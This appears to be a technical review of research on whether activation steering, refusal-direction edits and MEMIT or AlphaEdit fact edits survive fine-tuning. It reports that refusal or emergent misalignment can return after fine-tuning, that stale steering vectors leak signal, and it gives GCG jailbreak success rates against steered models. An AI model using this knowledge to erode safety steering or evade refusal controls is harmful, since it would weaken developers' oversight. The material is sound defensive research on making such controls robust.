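*ρ = (‖dᵀW_fine-tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖)*

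The double bars stand for a vector's length. The ratio is 0 if the matrix writes along *d* as strongly as it did just after the edit, and 1 if it writes as strongly as it did before the edit. It averaged 0.004 over the 20 runs and never reached 0.02. In the runs where refusal mostly returned, the average was 0.010. The ratio did not correlate significantly with how much of the behavior came back (*r* = 0.23, *p* = 0.32).

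The ratio has a weakness: a matrix could write along *d* as strongly as before but in response to quite different inputs. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the edit fine-tuning had cancelled. If *E* is the change that the edit made to the weights and *U* is the change that fine-tuning made, then

*reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²*

where *⟨U, E⟩* is the sum of the products of matching entries. Reversal is 1 if fine-tuning exactly undoes the edit. It averaged 0.09 percent, and the highest value was 0.79 percent, for SOLAR after supervised training, where refusal had returned to its original rate.

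So the behavior can return even if the weights don't revert to their old values. After fine-tuning, SOLAR refused as often as it had before steering, although over 99 percent of the edit was still in its weights. A developer would have had to test the behavior again, not just inspect the weights, to detect the change.

### Does the model route around the edit?

The workshop version of the study, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, attributed the recovery to "alternate pathways" that develop during fine-tuning. The final paper still favors this explanation, though Glass and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace any such pathway. A more mundane possibility is that fine-tuning changed the weights too little to reverse any edit, whether or not the behavior returned.

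They measure the size of the update along the steering direction relative to what the matrix originally wrote there:

*u(d) = ‖dᵀU‖ / ‖dᵀW_original‖*

This averaged 1.2 percent over all runs and 2.1 percent for refusal after supervised training. When an edit removes the direction completely, *E = −ddᵀW_original*, and substituting this into the definition of reversal gives

*reversal = u(d) × cos θ*

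where *θ* is the angle between the new write pattern *dᵀU* and the original one. The cosine is 1 if the two patterns point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Since it can't exceed 1, reversal can't exceed *u(d)*. After complete removal the steered write pattern has length zero, so *u(d)* also equals the vector recovery ratio, which stayed below 2 percent. Even an update aimed precisely at the old weights would have restored less than 2 percent of them. The small size of the update therefore guaranteed a low reversal score, and the low score is no evidence of a new pathway.

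The fine-tuning runs by Glass and colleagues changed the weights far less than some other supervised training does. Along random directions, the updates averaged 0.55 percent of the original weights, which suggests that the matrices as a whole moved by about half a percent. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured the same kind of distance in released models. The supervised stages of Olmo-3-7B moved its weights by 15 to 16 percent of their overall length, while stages of DPO and reinforcement learning moved them by about 0.15 percent or less. Full-parameter training, which Glass and colleagues used, is a worst case in how many weights can change, but a stage that moved the weights as far as Olmo's supervised stages did could overwrite more of an edit.

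Rounding may have kept the updates small as well. Shiromani found that when training stores weights only in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, rounding cancels small updates, and 36 to 99 percent of a small Qwen model's weights never change. Glass and colleagues list bfloat16 as the precision of their supervised runs. If they kept no higher-precision copy of the weights during training, many weights could not have changed back.

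A small update can still change behavior sharply. Shiromani found that supervised training stages shifted models' output probabilities about five times as far as random weight changes of the same size, and that DPO shifted them 400 to 23,000 times as far. A half-percent change that brings refusal back is therefore not surprising.

The random-direction baseline tests whether fine-tuning affected the steering direction at all. On average, *u(d)* was 2.9 times as large as the same quantity for 1,000 random directions, so the edit's survival can't be explained by fine-tuning leaving that direction alone. But a higher ratio did not mean that more of the original behavior returned. In refusal-suppressed models, the ratio was 4.1 after RLHF, where refusal barely returned, and 2.5 after supervised training, where most of it did. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because most of them probably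 correspond to nothing the model uses. Comparing *d* with the direction for an unrelated behavior would show whether fine-tuning had affected *d* in particular.

The cosine is the most informative of these measurements because it doesn't depend on the size of the update. It averaged 0.071 in the six runs on models that had lost the refusal direction completely. Two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the new pattern slightly resembled the old write pattern, but nearly everything that fine-tuning wrote along *d* was new. If training had continued the same way until the new pattern was as long as the original, it would have reversed only about 7 percent of the edit. This is fair evidence that fine-tuning was not partway through restoring the old weights.

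However, it does not show that the model had stopped using the refusal direction. A new write pattern along *d* still uses that direction, and if the pattern lines up with the average activation *μ*, it adds a nearly constant push toward refusal. The push can be large even though the weight change is small. Gröger and colleagues showed that constant pushes can produce most of the effect of fine-tuning. They replaced each trained LoRA update with one constant vector per matrix and kept 85 percent of the improvement on 17 tasks and 86 percent on nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or persona. They did not test refusal or steered models. A model pushed toward refusal on every input might also refuse harmless requests more often, but Glass and colleagues did not measure this.

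A simpler explanation is possible for Qwen3 and SOLAR, the two models in which refusal returned most. Their edits only weakened the refusal direction, so part of the signal remained, and later layers may have learned to respond to it more strongly. The researchers measured only the output matrices they had edited, so they would have missed such a change in the matrices that read from the residual stream.

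### Evidence from related experiments

In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) looked more directly at where a blocked behavior reappears. The researchers took a small model that labels names in text and set to zero the half of its neurons that responded most to place names. The model's accuracy on a standard 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.94 to 0.03, and two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.92. The concept had moved into earlier layers, often into neurons that already responded to something similar. But the retraining taught exactly the task that the edit had damaged, so it strongly favored rebuilding the concept.

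Two newer studies concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features, or interpretable directions, behind this behavior at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, and penalized the model during fine-tuning for strengthening them. The penalty prevented most of the misalignment after one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with more passes.

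Misalignment came back even when they froze every layer after the twentieth, so its return did not depend on changes to the later layers. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model during generation, which showed that the signal was already present at that layer. A new search there found other features that could control the behavior, and penalizing these along with the original set kept misalignment lower. This is much better evidence of rerouting than a comparison of weights can provide, but it may not carry over to embedded steering. The penalty kept pushing the model away from the blocked features, whereas nothing stops ordinary fine-tuning from writing along an edited direction again.

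Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the opposite pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf edited the weights after training in three ways to clear a small set of directions that carried the misalignment, but the misalignment remained after all three edits. After the sharpest edit, about 97 percent of the activation pattern behind the behavior had re-formed inside the directions the edit was meant to clear, so the behavior had not moved elsewhere.

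Nadaf also tried to prevent the misalignment in two ways. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing them from the weight updates had no effect. The result comes from one model and concerns a different behavior, but it shows that weight changes poorly predict which directions a model's activations will use.

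### The missing experiments

Glass and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by steering the fine-tuned models again, but they did not run this test. For example, they could have projected the same direction out of the activations at run time in the Llama-3-8B that refuses 45 percent of requests. If refusal falls back to around 4 percent, fine-tuning has restored the direction with new weights. If it stays near 45 percent, as they expect, refusal now depends on something else, and "routing around" is the right description. A partial fall would suggest some of each.

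They also expect the edit to survive LoRA because they think a low-rank update has less freedom to disturb it. But the subtracted matrix *ddᵀW* is the product of one column, *d*, and one row, *dᵀW*, so it has rank one, and a rank-one LoRA update could cancel the edit to a matrix exactly. It would take an experiment to show whether training would produce that update. The study tested neither LoRA nor quantization.

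It also lacks a comparison with ordinary training. A developer could train a model to answer briefly or to stop refusing, without steering it, and then put it through the same OpenOrca run. A preservation of 0.31 would be a good result if such a model kept only a tenth of its new behavior, but would suggest that steering is fragile if the model kept nine tenths.

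## Run-time steering when the model beneath it changes

Run-time steering does not change the model's weights, so fine-tuning has no edit to erase. If someone runs the model without the steering code, the operator only has to turn the code back on. Fine-tuning can cause two less obvious failures while the code is still running.

One is a stale vector. The developer extracted the direction *d* from the original model, and the fine-tuned model may represent the same behavior along a different direction, *d₂*. Suppose an activation contains an amount *s* of *d₂* and the code projects out *d*. If *θ* is the angle between the two directions, the amount left along *d₂* is

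*s − s(d₂ᵀd)(dᵀd₂) = s(1 − cos²θ) = s sin²θ*

At 20 degrees, 12 percent of the signal gets through. This rises to 50 percent at 45 degrees and 75 percent at 60. Steering by a fixed shift is less sensitive to drift, because a push along *d* still contributes cos *θ* of its length along *d₂*, which is 94 percent at 20 degrees and 50 percent at 60.

The other failure may be that later layers learn to produce the behavior from a different signal, so that no single direction controls it any more. Steering the fine-tuned model with a newly extracted vector helps to tell the two failures apart, because a new vector fixes the first but not the second.

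New routes to a removed behavior seem less likely with run-time steering than with embedded steering, because customers will usually fine-tune with the steering code off. If a chatbot still flatters users during training, training puts no pressure on it to develop a second route to flattery. By contrast, the edited models that Glass and colleagues trained could no longer fit the refusals in their training data, and training pushed them to regain that ability. This is an inference from how training works. Fine-tuning the same model once with the steering code on and once with it off would test it.

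### How far directions move

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction during ordinary fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with seven or eight billion weights, for ten passes over 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues. At successive checkpoints, they re-extracted the direction in every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the starting direction.

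The direction moved in all three models, most sharply during the first pass, so even a short fine-tuning run could make a stored vector outdated. The drift tended to grow with depth in the Llama models. In Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers but also large in the deep ones. Some of any measured angle is noise, because extracting the vector twice from the same model with different prompts would not give identical results.

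Over the same training, the average success rate of attacks on Llama 2 rose from 6 to 61 percent, and Du and colleagues suspected that the direction's drift was a cause. They repeated the training with a penalty for changing how much of the original direction the activations contained. The direction drifted less, and the average attack success rate ended at 29 percent, with no loss in reasoning scores. On Llama 3, the same penalty lowered the rate only from 71 to 63 percent. Drift is at most part of the explanation, and the penalty may also have preserved refusal in other ways.

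In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code-writing models, training on harmful data rotated directions associated with harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees, or 20.4 degrees with a defense in place. By the formula above, projecting out the old direction would leave 66 percent of a signal along the new one in the undefended models and 12 percent in the defended ones.

The refusal direction depends on the training method as well as the data. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three base models to refuse, using plain supervised training, supervised training on written safety reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and produced a different one. Training on written reasoning gave the most distinct direction in all three models. The other two methods gave more similar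 directions, but in Gemma-2-9B the cosine between them still fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. ORPO used a somewhat different set of prompts, so the data could account for part of its difference.

A single cosine can miss other changes. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, represent refusal as a cone, which contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with no negative amounts. They separate three changes during fine-tuning:

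- **Directional drift:** activations on harmful prompts contain less of the original cone's directions. (Du and colleagues use "drift" for the movement of the refusal direction itself.)
- **Geometric distortion:** the cone itself moves, or activations bunch along a few of its directions.
- **Task-safety interference:** part of the change that training makes to an activation lies along the refusal directions. The measure is the length of that part divided by the length of the whole change.

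To measure how far the cone has moved, they extract a new one from the fine-tuned model and compute

*drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖\**

The columns of *B₀* and *Bₜ* are the *k* old and *k* new directions, and the starred bars stand for the sum of a matrix's singular values. The result is 0 if both sets span the same space and 1 if their spans are perpendicular. With one direction in each set, it reduces to 1 − |cos *θ*|.

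If harmful prompts still contain the old direction, but less of it, amplifying it has a weaker effect, while adding a fixed shift may still work. If the cone has moved, both methods may need a new vector to replace the stored one. High interference is a warning sign that training is pushing along the directions the steering depends on.

Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. The cone moved, interference rose, and harmful prompts activated the old directions less. After LoRA training, attacks succeeded 69 to 75 percent of the time. Because all of these changed together, the curves don't establish which change caused which.

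The RefusalGuard defense is better evidence. It freezes the weights, learns small edits to the activations, and penalizes any part of an edit that lies along the original refusal directions. After training on the same ten examples, attacks succeeded at most 2 percent of the time. The same kind of edit without the penalty quickly damaged refusal, so the penalty preserved refusal. However, accuracy on a math test was lower with RefusalGuard, at 67 percent, than after LoRA, at 76 percent.

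### Refusal without its direction

A behavior's direction can move while the behavior gets stronger. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. They mixed 500 examples of harmful and harmless requests into each task to protect safety. They trained some models to imitate written answers to these requests, including refusals, and others to match the original model's output scores on them.

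Training Mistral to imitate written answers made it much stricter. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests averaged 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, and its refusal rate on harmless requests that looked dangerous was 53.4 points higher. Training it to match the original model's outputs changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Yet the refusal direction changed more in the stricter models, so a developer can't conclude from good safety scores that an old steering vector still fits the fine-tuned model.

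Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then extracted a new refusal direction from each fine-tuned model and projected it out at run time. In Llama models trained to imitate written answers, most refusals remained. This is close to the test that Glass and colleagues did not run, although these models had not been steered before fine-tuning. The result suggests that refusal can come to depend on more than the direction a developer would extract, in which case recomputing the vector would not restore control.

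However, they always extracted the direction at the same layer and token position. If training had moved the refusal signal elsewhere, they could have removed the wrong vector.

### Keep the old vector or compute a new one?

Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering over embedded steering where possible, because a developer can recompute the vector after fine-tuning. They did not test this advice. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that an old refusal vector worked better than a recomputed one.

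They used Llama-2-7B-chat and a version that others had fine-tuned on medical data. In each model, they searched for the layer and token position that gave the most effective refusal direction, and found it at layer 14 and the last token of the prompt in the original model, but at layer 13 and the fifth token from the end in the medical one. They then strengthened each direction *d* in the medical model by adding a small multiple of *ddᵀW* to each output matrix *W* of a single layer. Amplifying the direction in those matrices' outputs at run time would have the same effect, so the result also bears on run-time steering.

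The researchers attacked each version with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when a user appends it to a harmful request. The table shows the attack's success rate, in percent, on 100 harmful requests.

| Direction strengthened | Layer edited | GCG attack | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 0 |
| Original | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Original | 14 | 20 | 1 |
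| Recomputed | 13 | 25 | 0 |
| Recomputed | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Recomputed minus original | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Recomputed minus original | 14 | 18 | 1 |

The best result, 4 percent, came from combining the old direction with the layer found in the new model. Reusing both the old direction and the old layer would have given 20 percent. Searching the fine-tuned model again was therefore worthwhile, even though the search produced a worse vector. The chosen layer, the token position or both changed in all five fine-tuned models that Chhabra and colleagues studied. In a medical version of Gemma 2, the layer changed from 31 to 21.

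In a comparison on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, fine-tuning had reduced layer 13's output along each direction by about a quarter, mostly because of changes in earlier layers. Since both directions had lost about the same amount, this reduction could not explain why the old direction worked better.

The results differed because the edit was more selective with the original direction than with the recomputed one. The edit adds a push proportional to the amount that the layer already writes along the direction. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply, the layer wrote much more along the original direction for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Along the recomputed direction, it wrote only slightly more for harmful prompts. Strengthening the original direction therefore pushed the model toward refusal mainly when the request was harmful.

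This explanation is plausible, but the directions compared came from different token positions as well as different models, and neither direction was selective at the fifth token from the end. A direction extracted from the medical model at the last token might have worked as well as the original, but the attack comparison did not include one. The explanation also covers only steering that scales with the activation, because a fixed shift adds the same push to every prompt and is therefore not selective in this way to begin with.

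The comparison covers only one fine-tuned model, a medical model whose ordinary refusals were nearly intact. Without steering, it complied with none of the 100 plain harmful requests. The experiment therefore measured extra resistance to an optimized attack. The old vector might not have the same advantage in a model that had stopped refusing.

Chhabra and colleagues used old directions in more damaged models but did not test recomputed ones there. Their full method, SPECTRA, limits the edit to the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. A financial version of Gemma 2 complied with 21 percent of plain harmful requests before the edit and none after it, and the success rate of GCG jailbreak attacks fell from 66 to 1 percent. In a legal version of Llama 2, the GCG success rate fell less, from 66 to 43 percent. Across all five models, SPECTRA raised refusals of harmless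 instructions by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 94 points for a fixed shift along the refusal direction.

Evidence from mathematical reasoning suggests that a steering vector works better on the model it was trained for than on a related one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained to improve math performance in instruction-tuned or math-tuned models gave related base models 28 to 74 percent of the gain from the base models' own vectors. These vectors were trained, not computed by averaging activations, and were moved from fine-tuned models to base models, so the result may not apply to an old refusal vector used in a newer model.

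Recomputing can also fail because the extracted direction is unstable. For this reason, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) kept the original refusal direction after extracting new ones repeatedly during fine-tuning. Extraction takes only a few hundred prompts, so a developer can try both the old vector and a new one at several layers and keep whichever controls the behavior best.

### Side effects in the fine-tuned model

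A steering vector can lower the score for an unwanted behavior without working as intended. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at a workshop of the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, compares the effects of steering meant to suppress social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

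The researchers suggest that fine-tuning concentrates activations along fewer directions, so the vector for one behavior overlaps more with the vectors for others. Even as a hypothesis, this gives developers a reason to check more than the score for the behavior they are steering. If steering stops the insurance firm's chatbot from flattering customers, the firm should also check that the chatbot can still tell a customer that a form is correct.

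Fine-tuning can also change how later layers process a vector injected at the same place. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model to detect steering, then predicted how an injected vector would change later activations in the original and fine-tuned models. The two predicted changes pointed in different directions. The fine-tuned model reported steering when the researchers injected the change predicted for it, but not when they injected the change predicted for the original model.

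### Recovery without any retraining

Steering can also lose its effect partway through an answer, even when the weights don't change. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. While each model answered, they added a vector for an unrelated concept at every token. They set the strength of each vector so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

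In one example, a vector for body positions made Llama-3.3-70B discuss standing, sitting and lying down instead of probability. While still being steered, the model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. It visibly restarted in 7.4 percent of steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, did so in under 1 percent. The larger model was also trained differently, so size may not be the cause.

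Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues also tried vectors made from Wikipedia text instead of their usual ones, which came from a tool that decomposes activations into interpretable features. The recovery rate with the Wikipedia vectors was 3.6 percent, so the effect did not depend on that tool.

They next tested whether the off-topic text alone could trigger a restart. They gave the same model the opening of a steered answer and let it continue with steering off. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of trials, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model in the matched test. About 95 percent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. A restart therefore doesn't require the model to detect the steering, because the off-topic text can be enough to trigger one.

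Another control tested how much of the improvement after a correction came from having relevant text to continue. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued a relevant passage that the researchers supplied, and 54.5 when it continued from its own correction. Relevant text accounted for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that counters the steering.

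There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that distinguished relevant answers from mismatched ones, and setting them to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Zeroing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2 percent, within the margin of error of the original.

Changing the prompt or the training also made recovery more common. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8 percent. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction produced more restarts, although the same share of them succeeded. Customer data with many such corrections could therefore weaken run-time steering a little, even if the vector still fits the model.

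These rates may not predict what happens when steering targets a safety behavior. The study used vectors meant to pull the model away from the question, so it had obviously irrelevant text to correct. A model steered to be less flattering still answers the question, so its text may contain nothing that triggers a restart. Steering a safety-trained model toward a harmful answer might have the opposite result, since the opening of that answer could prompt a refusal. McKenzie and colleagues leave safety steering as an open question. They also counted only explicit restarts, so their figures would not include cases where the model drifted back to its old behavior without announcing a correction.

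## Edited facts after fine-tuning

Steering weakens a behavior without putting anything specific in its place, whereas knowledge editing installs a replacement. For example, an edited model might name baseball as Michael Jordan's sport instead of basketball. Fine-tuning that model could weaken the new answer, bring back the old one, or both. These effects are separate because a model that stops answering "baseball" might answer "tennis" rather than "basketball".

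### How an editor changes one fact

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, an editing method that treats the output matrix *W* of an MLP as a lookup table. At the last token of "Michael Jordan", the matrix receives a key vector *k*, and its output *Wk* adds information about Jordan to the residual stream. Later attention layers read that information when the model names his sport.

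MEMIT first searches for a vector that makes the model answer "baseball" when added to the residual stream at that token. It then divides the work of producing this vector among several layers (3 to 8 in the six-billion-weight model GPT-J). In each layer, the key should produce some extra output *r*, while the keys of other subjects should produce nearly the same output as before. For a single fact, the least-squares solution is

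*Δ = r kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹*

Here *Δ* is the change to *W*, and *C* summarizes the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text. Multiplying by *k* shows how much of the extra output the edit delivers:

*Δk = r × a / (1 + a), where a = kᵀC⁻¹k*

The number *a* is large if the key vector points in directions that are rare among other keys. MEMIT can then make nearly all of the change without disturbing much else.

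AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protects other facts more strictly. It collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component (their null space), and confines the edit to them. If *P* is the projection onto these directions, the formula for a first edit of one fact reduces to

*Δ = r (Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)*

A key with no component in the null space gets no extra output. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, Fang and colleagues measured success rates of 99 percent for AlphaEdit and 66 percent for MEMIT.

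### How many edits survive

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested 232 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and training method. They edited 100 to 10,000 facts, then fine-tuned the models on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions. They used full-parameter training, LoRA, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

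The edits came from two datasets. CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones, and an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one. zsRE contains real-world facts and has a stricter test, which requires the new answer to be the most probable of all. The table gives success rates on zsRE, in percent.

| Model | Method | Edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full-parameter |
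|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100 | 99 | 89 | 98 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1,000 | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 100 | 80 | 58 | 81 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 1,000 | 78 | 44 | 81 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93 | 55 | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 100 | 86 | 76 | 23 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 1,000 | 51 | 47 | 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93 | 50 | 24 |

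Full-parameter training cut the success of 100 MEMIT edits from 86 to 23 percent on Llama-2 and left it at 98 percent on GPT-J. The 23 percent on Llama-2 may not include any surviving edits, because zsRE facts are true and a model can already know some of them. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J answered 26 percent correctly.

The contrast between Llama-2 and GPT-J probably has more to do with the training runs than with the models. After full-parameter training, the edited Llama-2 averaged only 36 percent on the eight tasks it had been trained for, compared with 78 percent after LoRA, so the training may have damaged the model generally, including its edits. GPT-J also learned less from full-parameter training (37 percent, compared with 61 percent after LoRA), and its edits may have lasted because the training had little effect.

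The LoRA runs on Llama-2 are better evidence because the model did learn the tasks. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the model averaged 80 percent on the tasks after fine-tuning, while the success rate of the edits fell from 93 to 50 percent.

The subject of the training data may matter too. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of their runs with HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require factual knowledge. In five of the six, fewer edits survived than after the commonsense training, and the largest gap was 14 percentage points.

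A success rate can hide turnover, since fine-tuning can undo some edits and complete others that had failed. For example, an editor tried to change an actress's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "United States", and only after fine-tuning did it answer "English". Cheng and colleagues therefore also report an edit flip ratio:

*flip ratio = edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed after it / all edits*

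The flip ratios in the 2025 version of the paper are inconsistent with its success rates. For 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, success fell from 99.1 to 94.3 percent after fine-tuning. Only 0.9 percent of the edits had failed at first and could have become successful, so at most 5.7 percent can have gone from success to failure. The paper reports a flip ratio of 22.4 percent. Either the ratio used a different test of success or the paper contains an error, so the raw success rates are safer to use.

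### Edited facts and pretrained facts

To test whether fine-tuning wears away all knowledge equally, Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the same model had learned in pretraining. They chose only facts the model knew confidently, and removed training texts that shared content words with the test prompts or their true answers.

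The editing methods included MEMIT, its single-fact predecessor ROME, and MALMEN, which computes the weight change with a separately trained network. The table shows the percentage of edited facts for which Llama 3 8B still gave the intended answer after supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

| Editing method | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37 | 82 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63 | 83 |
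| MALMEN | 82 | 82 |

Every edit had worked before fine-tuning. Editing had already lowered the score on pretrained facts from 100 to about 80 percent, and fine-tuning barely changed that score. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers a probability above 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent for pretrained answers, so an edit can be fragile even when the model gives its answer a very high probability.

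Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last because the model learned them from many differently worded texts, whereas an edit changes a few layers using one form of sentence. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL lasted best when the training data consisted of short factual statements in the same format as the edits, which is consistent with this explanation. But all the edited facts were false and all the pretrained ones were true, so the rest of the network may have counteracted the edits. Adding true facts that the model lacked would distinguish between the two explanations. MALMEN's advantage is also hard to interpret, because MALMEN edited the last layers of the model and ROME edited an early one.

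### Does the null space make edits fragile?

Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's after fine-tuning. They attribute this to AlphaEdit's use of the null space, the directions that existing knowledge doesn't constrain. Fine-tuning can overwrite an edit there without affecting the model's other knowledge.

The success rates only partly support this. AlphaEdit did much worse than MEMIT on Llama-2 with LoRA. But with 1,000 edits, the two methods ended with about the same success rate on GPT-J, and on GPT2-XL AlphaEdit lost 41 percent of its successful edits while MEMIT lost 44 percent. The Llama-2 comparison is also uneven at 1,000 edits, because MEMIT had installed only about half of its edits before fine-tuning, and those may have been the easiest to keep.

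The explanation also lacks a reason for the weights to move. In plain gradient descent, each training token changes *W* by a multiple of *gkᵀ*, where *k* is the token's key and *g* measures how the loss depends on the layer's output. If the training keys have no component in the null space, then *kᵀP* = 0, and the absence of constraint would protect the edit because the update doesn't change the edit's part of the matrix.

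In real training, however, the commonsense questions may produce keys unlike those of the Wikipedia facts, and common optimizers rescale each entry of an update separately, which can push the update into new directions. Fine-tuning could therefore overwrite the edits, but this doesn't explain why it should affect AlphaEdit more than MEMIT, because MEMIT's formula also favors rarely used directions, though less strictly.

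Changes in the key could be a better explanation. If training alters the layers before the edit, "Michael Jordan" arrives with a new key *k′*, and AlphaEdit's change now produces

*Δk′ = r × (Pk)ᵀk′ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)*

If the original key has length 10 and its null-space part has length 1, a shift of length 0.5 directly opposite that part changes the key by only 5 percent but halves the edit's output. Such shifts are plausible, because Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed GPT-J's activations far more than editing did. A researcher could test whether these shifts weaken edits by fine-tuning only the layers after the edit, which would leave its key unchanged.

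### Training only some of the layers

Cheng and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit facts in layers 4 to 8 of Llama-2, then trained either only those layers or only the others. Surprisingly, they report that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer, even though it left the edited matrices unchanged.

The comparison probably contains an error. Its success rates for training all layers, 98 and 90.55 percent, are the same as the GPT2-XL rates in the paper's main results, which give much lower rates for Llama-2. The table shows both sets of rates for CounterFact edits and DoRA.

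| Layers trained | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given in the layer comparison | 98 | 90.6 |
| All, as given for Llama-2 in the main results | 61 | 56.9 |
| Edited layers only | 66 | 57.8 |
| Unedited layers only | 72 | 60.3 |

Training only the unedited layers removed slightly fewer edits than training all layers did in the main results, but it still removed many. Edit success had been 99 to 100 percent before training, and a model choosing at random between the two answers would score 50 percent. As with embedded steering, an edit can lose its effect while the edited weights stay in place, and here those weights had not changed at all. An edit works only if earlier layers keep producing its key and later layers keep responding to its output.

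Wen and Zhang's layer experiments fit this account. They edited an early layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, then trained only the layers after the fortieth. The edited facts lasted as well as the pretrained ones. When they instead trained five neighboring layers at a time, edits degraded most when those layers were centered on the edited one. The unedited layers that Cheng and colleagues trained included those just before and after the edit, so training could disturb both the edit's key and the response to its output.

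### Does the old answer return?

Cheng and colleagues did not report how often the old answer became the model's main answer again. Their CounterFact scores are partial evidence, because an edit fails that test when the new answer is no longer more probable than the old one. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama-2, 48 percent failed after LoRA fine-tuning. The old answer was not necessarily the model's main answer in those cases, because both answers may have been improbable by then.

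After a fact has been edited, fine-tuning can restore the original answer or produce a third one. In one example, an edit changed the origin of an Indian television series to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again. In another, an edit changed a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

Wen and Zhang measured whether the old answer returned for 50 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL during further training on web text. They sorted the first word of each reply into the new answer, the old answer, a related term or something else. The new answer's probability fell quickly and related terms took its place, while the old answer stayed improbable. In one case, the original model gave "Microsoft" a probability of 0.26 as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. ROME changed the answer to "Apple", at 0.99. After two passes through the training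 data, the leading answers were "Intel" at 0.25 and "Nokia" at 0.15, and "Microsoft" was not among the top three.

Wen and Zhang's conclusion that ROME erases old knowledge well is too strong, because other researchers have recovered the old answers from edited models. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split each matrix that ROME had edited into components ranked by size and dropped the largest, where the edit tends to be concentrated. They used no training and no information about the edit. In the best settings, the resulting model's next token matched the original model's in 95 percent of cases for GPT2-XL, 80 percent for Llama 3 and 63 percent for Qwen2.5.

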